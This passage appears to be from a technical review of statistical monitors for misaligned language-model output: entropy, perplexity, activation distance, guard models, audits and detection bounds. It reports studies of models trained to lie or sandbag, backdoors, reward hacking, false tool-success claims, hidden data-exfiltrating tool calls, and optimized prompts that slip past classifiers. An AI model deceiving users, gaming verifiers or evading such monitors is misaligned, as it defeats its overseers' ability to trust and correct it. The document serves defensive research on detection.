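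This detector requires 50 extra questions per response, which takes far more compute than logging entropy, and it doesn't use the entropy of the suspect answer. It is still a useful test of whether lying detectably affects token probabilities.

Cooney and colleagues first tested prompted lying. They chose trivia questions that a model could answer correctly and added one of 64 prompts encouraging honesty or one of 64 encouraging lying. They ran this test on 31 open models with 2 billion to about a trillion parameters. The detector did better on more capable models.

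They then built 13 models that conceal certain behaviors. One assumes that the user is a woman. When asked to translate a first-person account into French, it uses feminine grammatical forms, but when asked whether it knows the user's gender, it says no. Another deliberately does badly on math questions in English. To build each model, the researchers described the behavior in a system prompt, collected responses, had another model edit them, and fine-tuned the model on the edited responses without the prompt. They kept only test conversations in which the model's written reasoning showed that it knew what it was hiding.

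The next table compares the medians for prompted and trained lying. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies that the detector flags and the share of honest answers that it doesn't flag. A detector that flags nothing scores 0.50.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lying | Balanced accuracy, trained lying | AUROC, prompted lying | AUROC, trained lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of 50 answers | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
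| Existing probe of the model's internal activity | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| New probe, after asking "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

The log-probability detector became useless at its chosen threshold, which the researchers had set to flag 1 percent of harmless conversations. Its AUROC of 0.62 means that its scores still carried some information, but a better threshold could have improved accuracy only a little. An AI judge that read the written reasoning did much better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. That figure is inflated because the researchers had selected conversations in which the reasoning revealed the hidden knowledge.

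Training was not the only cause of the drop. Cooney and colleagues also gave the gender instructions to a model in its prompt, without fine-tuning, and the log-probability detector was near chance on these lies too. Its classifier had been trained on false answers to science questions, which are a different kind of lie from denying knowledge about the user. The "did you lie?" probe worked well on the prompted model, with a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so fine-tuning probably caused most of the probe's decline.

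Cooney and colleagues also question whether many trained models in earlier experiments were lying. They define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. A model fine-tuned to say that the sky is green might come to believe it or repeat it as a reflex. They raise this doubt about the LiarsBench backdoors, and the Qwen model with the name trigger is consistent with it, since it rated its wrong answers 0.87 for belief. GPT-5-Nano likewise labeled only 11 to 25 percent of the wrong answers from the six backdoored combinations as deceptive.

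On this view, the Qwen model may not have been lying, in which case a lie detector would have had no lie to detect. This doubt matters less to an operator, who would want to know that a model gives false answers to users with certain names whether or not the model believes those answers.

### Uncertainty about wording

Lying affects a model's uncertainty about its next token only indirectly. Suppose someone asks for the capital of Australia. An honest model might put 97 percent of its probability on "Canberra" and the rest on one alternative, for an entropy of 0.13 nats. If the prompt asks for a false answer, the model has several to choose from. It might put 50 percent on "Sydney," 30 percent on "Melbourne" and 20 percent on "Perth," for an entropy of 1.03 nats. If fine-tuning has taught it always to answer "Sydney," it might put 97 percent on that word and the rest on one alternative, for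 an entropy of 0.13 nats again.

An improvised lie may have high entropy, while a practiced one may be hard to distinguish from a truthful answer. Even an improvised lie can have low entropy if only one false answer is available, as with a yes-or-no question.

Fine-tuning on fixed examples is designed to lower the model's perplexity on those examples, so a model trained on lies learns to assign those lies higher probability. The effect can be strong. In Giordani's figures for insecure code, fine-tuning raised the average log-probability of an answer by 87 nats.

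Averaging entropy over a long response also makes a lie harder to detect. If ten tokens in a 500-token response carry the false claim, and the entropy at each is 1 nat higher than usual, the average rises by only 0.02 nats. In a reasoning model, the other 490 tokens may include a long, fluent plan for deceiving the user.

The same explanation is also consistent with the cases where token probability worked. Fine-tuning doesn't erase what a model learned earlier, so the old answer may keep some probability and make the new one less certain. Five of the six backdoored combinations fit this explanation. More training on the same false answers would probably narrow the gap, but Asad and colleagues used finished models, so they did not measure how it changed during training.

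## Can output statistics tell misaligned responses from harmless unusual ones?

Deception raised entropy in one model and lowered it in another, so an operator might prefer out-of-distribution detection, which flags any response that differs from normal traffic in either direction. It requires a record of normal operation but no examples of misconduct, so in principle it can catch failures that nobody has thought of. But harmless changes in traffic also produce unusual responses, so the monitor is useful only if it flags misaligned responses more often than equally unusual harmless ones.

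### Seven failures missing from the training data

Commercial and open guard models have trained on so many unsafe conversations that it is hard to find a failure that is new to them. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) therefore trained their own guard models on a deliberately narrow set of 85,164 conversations. They took users' messages from an existing collection, had a language model reply with varying degrees of harmful intent, and had another model judge how harmful each reply was. Their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), tests the monitors on seven kinds of failure absent from that training data.

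In four of the seven test sets, the whole conversation is unlike the training data. The first contains jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training, such as a harmful request written in a simple cipher. In the second, the assistant makes false claims about tool calls, either reporting success after a tool has returned an error or pretending to have a tool it lacks. In the third, the assistant makes tool calls that it hides from the user, such as emailing the user's data to a stranger. The fourth contains insecure code from the experiments on emergent misalignment.

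In the remaining three sets, the users' messages are ordinary and only the assistant's reply is unusual. The assistant may reveal a hidden malicious plan in its written reasoning (scheming), flatter the user extravagantly, or subtly push the user toward harmful behavior to gain control.

An AI judge found hardly any of these failures in the training data. It flagged at most 4 percent of sampled conversations for six of the kinds, and 7.8 percent for controlling behavior. Feng and colleagues attribute most of these flags to the judge's mistakes.

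As a control, MOOD includes 500 harmless conversations machine-translated into Swahili. They have the same kind of content as the ordinary safe conversations, so a monitor that flags them is reacting to the language.

### Perplexity and distance

Feng and colleagues combined the guard model with two measures of unusualness. One was the perplexity of each new conversation under a separate language model, which they had fine-tuned to predict safe conversations, including the user's messages.

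The other measure uses activations, the numbers that a network computes internally as it reads. Feng and colleagues recorded the guard model's activations at the last token of each safe conversation and fitted a multivariate normal distribution, a bell curve in many dimensions. The Mahalanobis distance of a new conversation is

d = √( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) )

Here x is the new list of activations, μ is the average list for safe conversations, and Σ describes how the activations vary together. With only two uncorrelated activations, a conversation 3 standard deviations from the mean on one and 4 on the other would have a distance of 5.

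The combined score is the guard model's score plus λ times the measure of unusualness. The researchers chose the largest λ that did not reduce recall on familiar kinds of unsafe conversation. They set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 1 percent of ordinary safe conversations. The table shows the percentage of each test set flagged by monitors based on Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters.

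| Test set | Guard model alone | With perplexity | With distance | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8 | 91.1 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 61.1 | 64.7 | 70.0 |
| False claims about tool calls | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8 | 0.1 | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 45.7 | 47.7 | 51.4 |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9 | 58.6 | 53.8 | 59.9 |
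| Controlling the user | 82.7 | 88.1 | 87.8 | 89.7 |
| Average of the sets above | 38.8 | 43.1 | 44.8 | 45.7 |
| Harmless Swahili | 0.0 | 10.9 | 98.4 | 97.8 |

The averages include the familiar unsafe conversations, which every monitor catches about equally well. For the seven unseen kinds alone, the averages are 31.3, 36.3, 38.1 and 39.2 percent, so measuring unusualness helps by 5 to 8 percentage points.

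With the distance measure, the monitor flagged a larger share of the harmless Swahili conversations than of any misaligned set. It flagged 98.4 percent of the Swahili conversations, which were unusual only in their language, but 1.8 percent of the conversations in which the assistant wrote code with security holes.

Perplexity was less sensitive to the change of language. This fits the finding in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* that the average log-probability per token barely differs between languages. But the switch to Swahili is the only harmless shift in the benchmark, so the experiment doesn't measure how often perplexity would flag other unfamiliar but harmless material, such as a new file format.

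### Flattery and false tool reports

Adding perplexity raised recall on extreme sycophancy from 49.9 to 58.6 percent but lowered recall on false claims about tool calls from 0.6 to 0.1 percent. Feng and colleagues explain the difference by looking at individual tokens. Sycophantic replies contain many tokens from flattering phrases that are rare in the safe conversations, while deceptive tool conversations contain only a few surprising tokens, and averaging over the whole conversation hides them.

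A false statement may not be surprising. In one MOOD example, a tool for creating playlists returns an error, but the assistant says the playlist "has been created successfully." Thousands of honest conversations contain nearly the same sentence, and it is false here only because the tool returned an error.

Recall on hidden tool calls also fell, from about 42 of the 1,488 conversations to one or two. This is probably because adding perplexity raised the scores of some odd but safe conversations, so the threshold had to rise to keep the false positive rate at 1 percent. Tool conversations with low perplexity would then have fallen below the threshold.

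The distance measure did better on hidden tool calls, with 8.5 percent recall, perhaps because it uses the activations at the last token instead of an average. When Feng and colleagues averaged the activations over all tokens, recall on this set dropped to 1.3 percent. Averaging may dilute the signal, but the drop could also occur because the guard model's training concentrates its judgment of safety at the last token.

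### A perplexity that isn't free

An operator can't get MOOD's perplexity score from logged token probabilities, because the score comes from a second language model that must read the entire conversation. Running that model takes roughly as much computation as running the guard model. The distance adds little computation once the guard model is running, but it requires access to the guard's internal activations.

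The deployed model's own perplexity would probably work less well than the separate model's, because training a model to flatter makes flattering words more probable, just as training it on lies makes lies more probable. The separate model gives flattering words a low probability because it was fine-tuned only on safe conversations.

The benefit of perplexity also varies between models. Feng and colleagues built monitors on five other models, and perplexity raised average recall by 2.8 to 5.4 points for four of them but by only 0.2 points for Gemma 2 27B. They suspect that this model, the largest Gemma, needed different training settings. The distance measure raised average recall by 2.6 to 7.6 points. With both measures added, a guard model with 1.5 billion parameters had an average recall of 36.7 percent, slightly better than the 36.0 percent of a 32-billion-parameter guard without them.

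Feng and colleagues got fewer false alarms on Swahili by asking an instruction-following model how certain it was that each conversation complied with a set of written rules. Adding this answer to the Gemma 2 9B guard score raised average recall to 41.2 percent, and the combined score flagged only 1.1 percent of the Swahili conversations. But this method requires a second model to read every conversation, and it slightly reduced recall for the smallest Qwen model.

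For the tool failures, training on examples of a related failure helped far more than any measure of unusualness. Adding the hidden tool calls to the guard's training data raised its recall on false claims about tools from 0.6 to 28.4 percent, and training on the false claims raised recall on hidden calls from 2.8 to 12.3 percent. But more varied training did not help everywhere; a guard trained on all the other failures still caught only 1.9 percent of the insecure code.

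### Jailbreaks and the first ten tokens

Jailbreaks are among the failures that MOOD's measures of unusualness helped most to detect, and researchers have also tried to detect them with statistics that take less computation. One older defense rejects prompts with high perplexity, which works against attacks that contain strings of gibberish but not against fluent ones. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested such a filter on 3,000 records, including 346 successful jailbreaks, and no record's perplexity exceeded any of the five thresholds tested.

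Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy*, looked at the model's reply instead. They reasoned that safety training makes a model confident both when it answers a harmless question and when it refuses a harmful one. A jailbreak pushes it into unfamiliar territory, so its first words should be less certain. Their system, SENTRY, generates only ten tokens and computes

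score = Σ wᵢ × (−ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th token and wᵢ is its importance. To find the importance, the software removes the token and measures how much the meaning of the sentence changes, using a stored list of word vectors. The weights add up to 1. If three tokens have probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 and weights 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the score is 0.76, compared with 0.47 if all three counted equally. Although Rubenbauer and colleagues call this predictive entropy, it is closer to a weighted version of the logarithm of perplexity.

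Each model was tested on 50 harmless prompts, 50 openly harmful ones and 50 harmful ones disguised with jailbreaks. For Llama 3 8B, the typical score was 0.15 for harmless prompts, 0.12 for openly harmful ones, which it refused, and 0.44 for jailbreaks. The next table compares SENTRY with Llama Guard 3 1B, a small guard model from Meta. The false positive rates are approximate, calculated from the published precision, recall and attack success rates.

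| Model attacked | SENTRY recall | SENTRY precision | SENTRY false positive rate | Llama Guard recall | Llama Guard precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 72% | 19% | 50% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98% | 62% | 33% | 40% | 91% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 98% | 53% | 40% | 22% | 69% |
| Llama 2 7B | 94% | 76% | 14% | 2% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 77% | 78% | 26% | 37% | 75% |
| Vicuna 13B | 33% | 70% | 22% | 85% | 91% |

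SENTRY's recall on the Llama models is impressive for such a simple statistic, but its false positive rates are very high. This is partly because Rubenbauer and colleagues chose a threshold at the 75th percentile of scores for harmless prompts, so about a quarter of those prompts exceed it. Attacks also made up at least a third of the test, so precision would be far lower at realistic base rates. Llama Guard was at a disadvantage in the comparison because it read only ten tokens, far fewer than it normally does.

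The experiment also doesn't show whether SENTRY detects harm or just odd prompts. The attack used on most of the models scattered color names and numbers through the text, told the model to play an unrestricted character, and asked it to communicate in code. It also banned common words such as "it," "as" and "however," which could make the first words of any reply less predictable. A request for a bread recipe disguised in the same way might have scored just as high, but the experiment included no disguised harmless prompts.

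Ordinary differences between harmless prompts can cause false alarms. When Rubenbauer and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on 2,000 prompts from another source, the typical score for the harmless ones was 0.24 instead of 0.15. The original threshold was 0.21, so SENTRY would probably have flagged more than half of the new harmless prompts, even though the researchers consider the original baseline fairly general.

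The direction of the effect depends on safety training, as the researchers expected. Vicuna, which has little safety training, scored 0.16 on jailbreaks and 0.19 on harmless prompts. Falcon3 resisted the attacks, and its refusals scored lower than its answers to harmless questions. An attacker could also search for prompts that keep the score low, but the experiment did not test this.

### Entropy between the layers

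A language model processes text through a stack of layers, often about 30, and only the last one produces the probabilities that an operator can log. In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) examined whether earlier layers contain better evidence of harmful requests. They used the logit lens, which converts a layer's activations directly into next-token probabilities, skipping the remaining layers. They then calculated the entropy of these probabilities for each prompt token at each of eight layers.

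They compared average entropy with measures of whether entropy rises or falls through the prompt. Kendall's τ is +1 if entropy rises steadily and −1 if it falls steadily. A simpler measure, monotonicity, is the share of steps on which entropy moves in the direction typical of harmful prompts, which was down for Llama and Qwen and up for Gemma. The table gives AUROCs for separating one set of harmful requests from ordinary chat, using entropy measured about two-thirds of the way through each network.

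| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average entropy | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| Kendall's τ | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Monotonicity | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.74 |

An average may work well on one model and poorly on another. Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that averages carry little signal, which is a fair description of Llama and Gemma but not of Qwen, where average entropy did better than Kendall's τ.

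The direction of entropy was less informative at the last layer. Averaged over six pairs of harmful and harmless datasets, the AUROC of Kendall's τ fell from 0.80 to 0.72 for Llama and from 0.80 to 0.46 for Gemma, but hardly changed for Qwen. An operator who can see only output probabilities would therefore lose part of this signal for Llama and all of it for Gemma. Average entropy, by contrast, was most informative at the last layer.

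The researchers then replaced the ordinary harmless prompts with harmless ones written to resemble harmful requests, such as a question about controlled substances for a story. Monotonicity's AUROC dropped from 0.94 to 0.35 for both Llama and Qwen, and from 0.76 to 0.44 for Gemma. An AUROC of 0.35 means that a harmless lookalike scores higher than a harmful request in about two of every three pairs.

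The signal therefore came from how people write certain requests, not from the harm in them, as Nikolenko and colleagues acknowledge. Prompt length may also have contributed, since they haven't compared their measures with length alone yet. They measured only the prompts, so the study doesn't show whether entropy distinguishes successful attacks from failed ones.

### Shifts in a safety classifier's scores

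Monitors can also look for unusual groups of conversations. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tracked the scores that four safety classifiers gave to streams of prompts. The monitor computed the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between the latest 100 or 200 scores and a fixed reference set of the same size. Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 of another kind, such as paraphrased harmful requests or real jailbreaks.

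Leong counted a detection only if the alarm came after the change and a matching stream without a change set off no alarm. The monitor succeeded in 694 of 800 runs, or 86.8 percent. With the shorter window, it took about 40 prompts on average to detect a change. Every changed stream eventually set off an alarm, so the other runs failed because of false alarms. In the streams without a change, the monitor raised false alarms 2.0 to 9.5 percent of the time, depending on the classifier.

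These results don't show that the monitor detects new ways of wording a harmful request. The prompts before the change were harmless and most of those after it were harmful, so, as Leong points out, an alarm could respond to the larger share of harmful prompts as well as to the new wording. A working classifier's average score should rise when more users ask for harmful things, even in the plainest language, so the alarm may go off when nothing is wrong with the classifier.

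An accident in the experiment suggests that harmless text can also trigger the monitor. One group of 300 prompts hid harmful passages in long, harmless documents, but the software cut every prompt to 1,000 characters, so the classifiers received only harmless text from 200 of them. The monitor still raised an alarm in 78 to 95 percent of runs, although harmful text remained in the other 100 prompts and may account for some of the alarms.

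Successful attacks, in contrast, can make the scores look normal. Leong collected 22 harmful prompts with added strings of characters that had been automatically optimized to fool one of the classifiers. Most scored near 0.01, like harmless prompts, and the monitor for that classifier missed the attack in 38 of 40 runs. The sample is small, but any attack that makes harmful prompts score like safe ones removes the change that the monitor is meant to detect.

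Ordinary variety in traffic also caused many more false alarms. Leong set a threshold using one collection of harmless prompts and then tested it on a mixture that included general chat, code and creative writing. The false alarm rate rose from 4.3 to 23.4 percent. Recalibrating the threshold on the mixture lowered the rate to 2.6 percent.

### The price of flagging the unusual

Lowering the guard model's threshold is a much simpler way to catch more failures than measuring unusualness. In MOOD, the Gemma 2 9B guard alone reached an average recall of 44.1 percent at a false positive rate of 2 percent, about the same as it reached at 1 percent with perplexity or distance added.

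The better choice depends on how much harmless traffic is unusual. Suppose a share s of it is as strange to the monitor as the Swahili conversations, and the monitor flags a share u of those. Its overall false positive rate is then

(1 − s) × 1% + s × u

The last column of the table gives the value of s at which this rate reaches 2 percent. If the amount of unusual traffic exceeds that value, the operator would do about as well or better by lowering the guard's threshold.

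| Added to the guard model | Average recall | Swahili flagged | Break-even share of unusual traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% | 10% |
| Distance | 44.8% | 98.4% | 1% |
| Distance, with 20 Swahili examples | 44.8% | 7.6% | 15% |

For the last row, Feng and colleagues added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data that defines normal activations. The share of Swahili conversations flagged fell from 98.4 to 7.6 percent, and average recall on the misaligned sets did not change. But the test contained no misaligned Swahili conversations, so it did not measure whether the monitor could still catch those.

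A flag for unusualness is a reason to look at a conversation, but rarely a reason to block it. With perplexity added, the monitor flagged the seven unseen kinds of failure about 36 times as often as ordinary safe conversations. Under the invented costs used earlier for failures that affect one response in 10,000, sending a conversation to an AI judge required a ratio of 5 and sending it to a human reviewer required 100, so a flag would justify only the AI judge. The monitor flagged the failures only 3.3 times as often as harmless Swahili conversations, and that ratio would justify no more than keeping a log.

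The remedy also depends on someone reading the unusual conversations before adding them to the reference data. Adding 20 examples will remove most of the false alarms if a new cluster comes from customers writing in Swahili, but it could make the monitor treat misbehavior as normal if the cluster comes from an agent quietly emailing customer files.

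## Is there a limit that no output statistic can pass?

MOOD's measures of unusualness missed misaligned responses that looked ordinary and flagged harmless ones that looked strange. A better statistic might separate misaligned responses from harmless ones more cleanly, but only if its values differ between the two groups. The size of that difference limits how well any alarm based on the statistic can tell them apart.

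### The total variation bound

The total variation distance, or TV, is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For a statistic sorted into categories, it is

TV = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

where pᵢ is the share of misaligned responses in category i and qᵢ is the share of harmless ones. Suppose 50 percent of harmless responses have low entropy, 30 percent medium and 20 percent high, while the shares for misaligned responses are 40, 30 and 30 percent. The gaps are 0.10, 0 and 0.10, so the TV is 0.10.

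An alarm goes off for some set of values. Its recall and false positive rate are the probabilities of that set among misaligned and harmless responses. The gap between these two probabilities can't exceed the largest gap for any set, so

recall − false positive rate ≤ TV

The limit is a standard result in hypothesis testing, and *On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples* (2022) applies it to privacy attacks. In the example, an alarm for high entropy has 30 percent recall and a 20 percent false positive rate, and reaches the limit exactly.

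With a false positive rate of 1 percent, the bound allows at most 11 percent recall. The statistic in the example can reach at most 1.5 percent, because no category is more than 1.5 times as common among misaligned responses as among harmless ones. A monitor with 40 percent recall and a 1 percent false positive rate, like the one in the earlier calculation of review costs, needs a statistic with a TV of at least 0.39.

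The TV also limits AUROC. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) gives the highest possible AUROC as ½ + TV − TV²/2, which is 0.595 for a TV of 0.10. The same paper shows that if n independent responses all come from the misaligned distribution or all from the harmless one, the TV between the two pools is at least 1 − 2 exp(−n TV²/2). With 1,000 responses and a TV of 0.10 per response, that is 0.987, so a statistic that is weak on single responses can expose a model in which every response has changed.

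Pooling, like averaging, is weak when failures are rare. If one response in 10,000 is misaligned, the TV per response falls to 0.00001, and the formula requires 100 billion responses to guarantee the same separation.

### Why summaries cannot add information

According to the data-processing inequality, calculating a summary can never increase the TV between two distributions. Anyone who has the full output can calculate the summary and use any alarm based on it, so the best alarm based on the full output is at least as good as the best one based on the summary.

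However, a summary can lose a difference because it gives different outputs the same value. In the earlier example about Australia, an honest model answered "Canberra" and a model trained to lie answered "Sydney," each with an entropy of 0.13 nats. The TV between their answers is close to 1, but the TV between their entropies is zero.

Combining entropy with length and word frequencies may recover some of the information that entropy alone loses. But if the outputs have the same distribution in the misaligned and harmless cases, any combination of statistics computed from them will too.

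### The same sentence, honest or deceptive

Suppose an agent tries to save a file and then tells the user, "The file was saved." The sentence is honest if the save succeeded, and deceptive if it failed and the agent knew. The words are the same in both cases, so their number, frequencies and embedding are too. Any alarm based on the sentence alone will therefore flag both cases at the same rate, which means its recall equals its false positive rate.

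The agent's token probabilities could still differ, because the agent computes them after reading the tool's reply. An error message might lower the probability of "saved" from 0.95 to 0.80, unless training had made the false report as likely as a true one.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, created a similar situation with 1,500 small yes-or-no classifiers. They simulated a dishonest developer who answers a query with the classifier's output for a different, similar input, then trained a neural network to detect the substitutions. The network's AUROC stayed at about 0.50 when its inputs were only the query and the yes-or-no answer, even with 1,400 queries per classifier and a network 200 times the size of the smallest one. Adding the classifier's raw score raised the average AUROC by 0.08.

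Whether a claim is honest may depend on a record outside the response. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for facts it could get only from a tool, such as an account balance, and made the tool return nothing usable. The AI judge that graded the answers also received what the tool returned, because a stated balance looks the same whether the model read it or invented it.

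The model gave a dishonest answer in 14.1 percent of 688 cases, usually by presenting a value that the tool's reply didn't support. It never did so when the reply was marked as an error. When the reply was marked as successful but the value was blacked out, the rate was 45.3 percent. Some of these answers may have come from careless reading rather than an attempt to deceive.

Sethi and colleagues then told the model to state whether retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED" before answering. Dishonest answers fell to 0.87 percent, and a simple text search could find the declared failures. The TV bound still applies, but the output now contains the missing fact, as long as the model declares failures truthfully. The declarations were accurate more than 99 percent of the time in these tests, though a model trying to hide a failure could write "OK."

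### One training record, two accounts of success

Moya, Thornley and Lin (*Verifier Errors in RLVR*, 2026) proved that a similar ambiguity can affect an entire training run. They assume that the verifier, the automatic check that decides rewards in RLVR, accepts every correct response but may also accept some wrong ones, which they call hacks. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the reward but makes fewer responses correct.

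In one experiment, a small Qwen model had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint that was wrong except for those two digits. After 20 rounds of training, the verifier accepted 99.4 percent of the model's responses to test prompts, but only 2.2 percent were correct.

Proposition 4.1 concerns a monitor that has the complete training record. This includes the prompts, responses, rewards, model parameters, token probabilities and gradients, which determine how training adjusts the parameters, as well as anything computed from these, such as output entropy. The proposition compares two accounts that both fit the verifier's decisions. In one, every accepted response is correct, while in the other, some are hacks.

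The proof imagines a training run under each account, with the same starting parameters and the same random numbers:

1. The two records are identical at the start.
2. If they are identical up to some step, the software picks the same prompt and the model writes the same response.
3. The verifier gives the same reward, because it never consults the true answer. Training therefore makes the same update, and the records are still identical after the step.

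By induction, the records are identical throughout, so the monitor makes the same decision under both accounts. If it raises an alarm, the alarm is false under the first account, and if it doesn't, it misses the hacks under the second. Averaged over the random numbers, the records have the same distribution under both accounts, so the total variation distance is zero and the detection rate equals the false alarm rate.

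Proposition 4.2 assumes that the monitor's operator knows that hacks exist and wants to find them. Suppose the verifier accepted responses A, B, C and D. In one account, A and B are correct and C and D are hacks. In a second account, C and D are correct and A and B are hacks. Both accounts produce the same record, so the monitor gives A the same label under both and must be wrong under one of them. If the monitor uses randomness, its probabilities of mislabeling A under the two accounts add to 1, so at least one is 50 percent or more.

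An entropy collapse in the record would therefore be consistent with the model having settled on either correct answers or hacks. Moya and colleagues also proved that no correction to training based only on this record can guarantee fewer hacks without sacrificing correct responses, so their remedy adds audits.

### What the proofs leave open

These results rule out guarantees that hold under every account consistent with the verifier but, as Moya and colleagues state, they do not show that every monitor fails on every task. In the digit task, anyone who knows the replacement rules can check the earlier digits and rule out the account in which the copied hints are correct. An AI judge that can solve the task has similar knowledge from outside the record. An entropy figure provides no such knowledge until somebody has measured how entropy relates to correctness in that system.

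The propositions also concern two descriptions of the same behavior, while an operator often wants to distinguish two different behaviors. A model that copies hints may well write shorter responses with lower entropy than one that applies the rules, and the proofs don't rule out catching the copying with an entropy alarm. But the operator can't conclude from the record alone that low entropy means copying, since a model that had mastered the rules might also have low entropy.

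Tests of a model's behavior have a related limit. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves that if a model can recognize when someone is testing it, good behavior in a finite set of tests doesn't establish that it will behave well elsewhere. Tests can still reveal faults. A monitor of live traffic observes the model's behavior outside the tests, but it usually lacks the correct answers that a test provides.

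Wording can also help identify a false claim of success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations in which a database showed whether the agent had completed its task. In 616, the agent reported an action, such as a refund, that had not happened. A classifier based on word frequencies, which took about a millisecond per conversation, separated these from real successes with an AUROC of 0.83 on new tasks. No AI judge exceeded 0.65, because the judges tended to treat confident closing messages as evidence of success.

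When the classifier flagged a tenth of the conversations, it caught 72 percent of the false claims, and half of its flags were correct. That implies a false positive rate of about 5 percent and a total variation distance of at least 0.67. The same sentence may appear in honest and dishonest conversations that otherwise differ considerably.

### When to trust a correlation on a new model

An operator who finds such a correlation needs evidence that it will hold for the next model, starting with a set of known failures. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) proves, in an idealized setting, that a detector trained only on correct statements usually can't determine whether a model makes errors, even with unlimited examples. An unfamiliar statement might be false, or it might be true but new to the detector. Adding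 labeled errors makes detection possible in every case the theory covers, though it may take an unlimited number of examples.

Labels for deception are harder to get than labels for factual errors. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently call deceptive or honest. Advani avoided much of this difficulty by comparing the agents' claims with a database. A mismatch shows that a claim was false, but not that the agent meant to deceive.

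The operator also needs a benign control, meaning a harmless change about as large as the harmful one, such as the harmless fine-tuning that Giordani's entropy comparison lacked. The relevant TV is between the harmfully and the harmlessly fine-tuned models, and it could be tiny even if both are far from the original.

Errors in setting the threshold can also make a detector look better than it is. An earlier test reported that a detector based on a model's internal activity caught at least 96 percent of deceptive responses at a false positive rate of 1 percent. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the test and corrected the code that set the threshold, the detector caught 73.2 percent.

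Finally, the correlation must stay stable across releases, tasks and kinds of failure. The table shows how Advani's classifier performed under different changes.

| Change between training and testing | AUROC |
|---|---|
| New tasks | 0.83 |
| New model family | 0.91 |
| From airline to retail conversations, or the reverse | 0.67 |
| From 2024 models and tasks to a newer version of the benchmark | 0.73 |

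The result for new model families is encouraging, but the classifier's training data included other models' attempts at the same tasks. A simpler version of the classifier improved from about 0.70 to between 0.79 and 0.83 when given 50 to 100 labeled examples of each kind from the new domain. An operator would therefore need new labels when the agent's work changes, and probably after major model updates.

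Accuracy can drop more when a detector meets a kind of failure it wasn't trained on. Goyal and colleagues trained lie detectors on four language models, using the text, token probabilities and internal activity from replies the models gave after being told to deceive. The average AUROC was 0.99 on this kind of lie and 0.67 on other kinds. On one of the other kinds, in which a model changes its multiple-choice answer under pressure, detectors that used only the text and eight numbers summarizing the token probabilities did slightly better than those that also used internal activity. The researchers suggest that the simpler summary was less specific to the lies in the training data.

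*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem with image classifiers. The internal features that best identified one collection of unfamiliar images made detection worse on other collections. Choosing the right features required knowing in advance what the unfamiliar images would be.

An operator can test whether a statistic is stable by setting its threshold on older releases and applying it unchanged to the newest one, using known failures and benign controls for each release. A statistic would fail this test if its direction reversed, as entropy's did between Qwen and GPT-OSS when the instructions asked for falsehoods.

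## What do audits and fixed test questions add?

In an audit, a person or a strong model determines whether a response was acceptable, and can use evidence outside the response, such as tool logs. With fixed test questions, the operator asks every version of a model the same questions and compares the answers. Both methods take far more work than logging entropy, so the operator has to decide where to use them.

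### Random audits and the 3/n rule

Suppose an operator picks n responses at random, audits them and finds nothing wrong. If a share p of all responses is misaligned, the probability of this clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5 percent and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3/n

because ln 0.05 is about −3. Any higher rate would produce a clean result less than 5 percent of the time, so the operator can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 3/n. A hundred clean audits put it below 3 percent. Getting below 1 percent takes 299, and getting below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000.

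Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that nobody observed in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can suggest a higher frequency than the real one, because 3/n is an upper limit, not an estimate. The rule also works for subgroups, but n then counts only the audits in that subgroup. If 40 of 1,000 clean audits were of conversations in Swahili, the limit is 0.3 percent for all traffic and 7.5 percent for Swahili.

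The limit holds only if the audited responses are chosen at random, so audits of responses that a monitor flagged don't count toward n. It also assumes that auditors recognize every failure. If they recognize only 80 percent, the limit rises to 3.75/n. The count restarts with each new release, because the earlier audits covered a different model.

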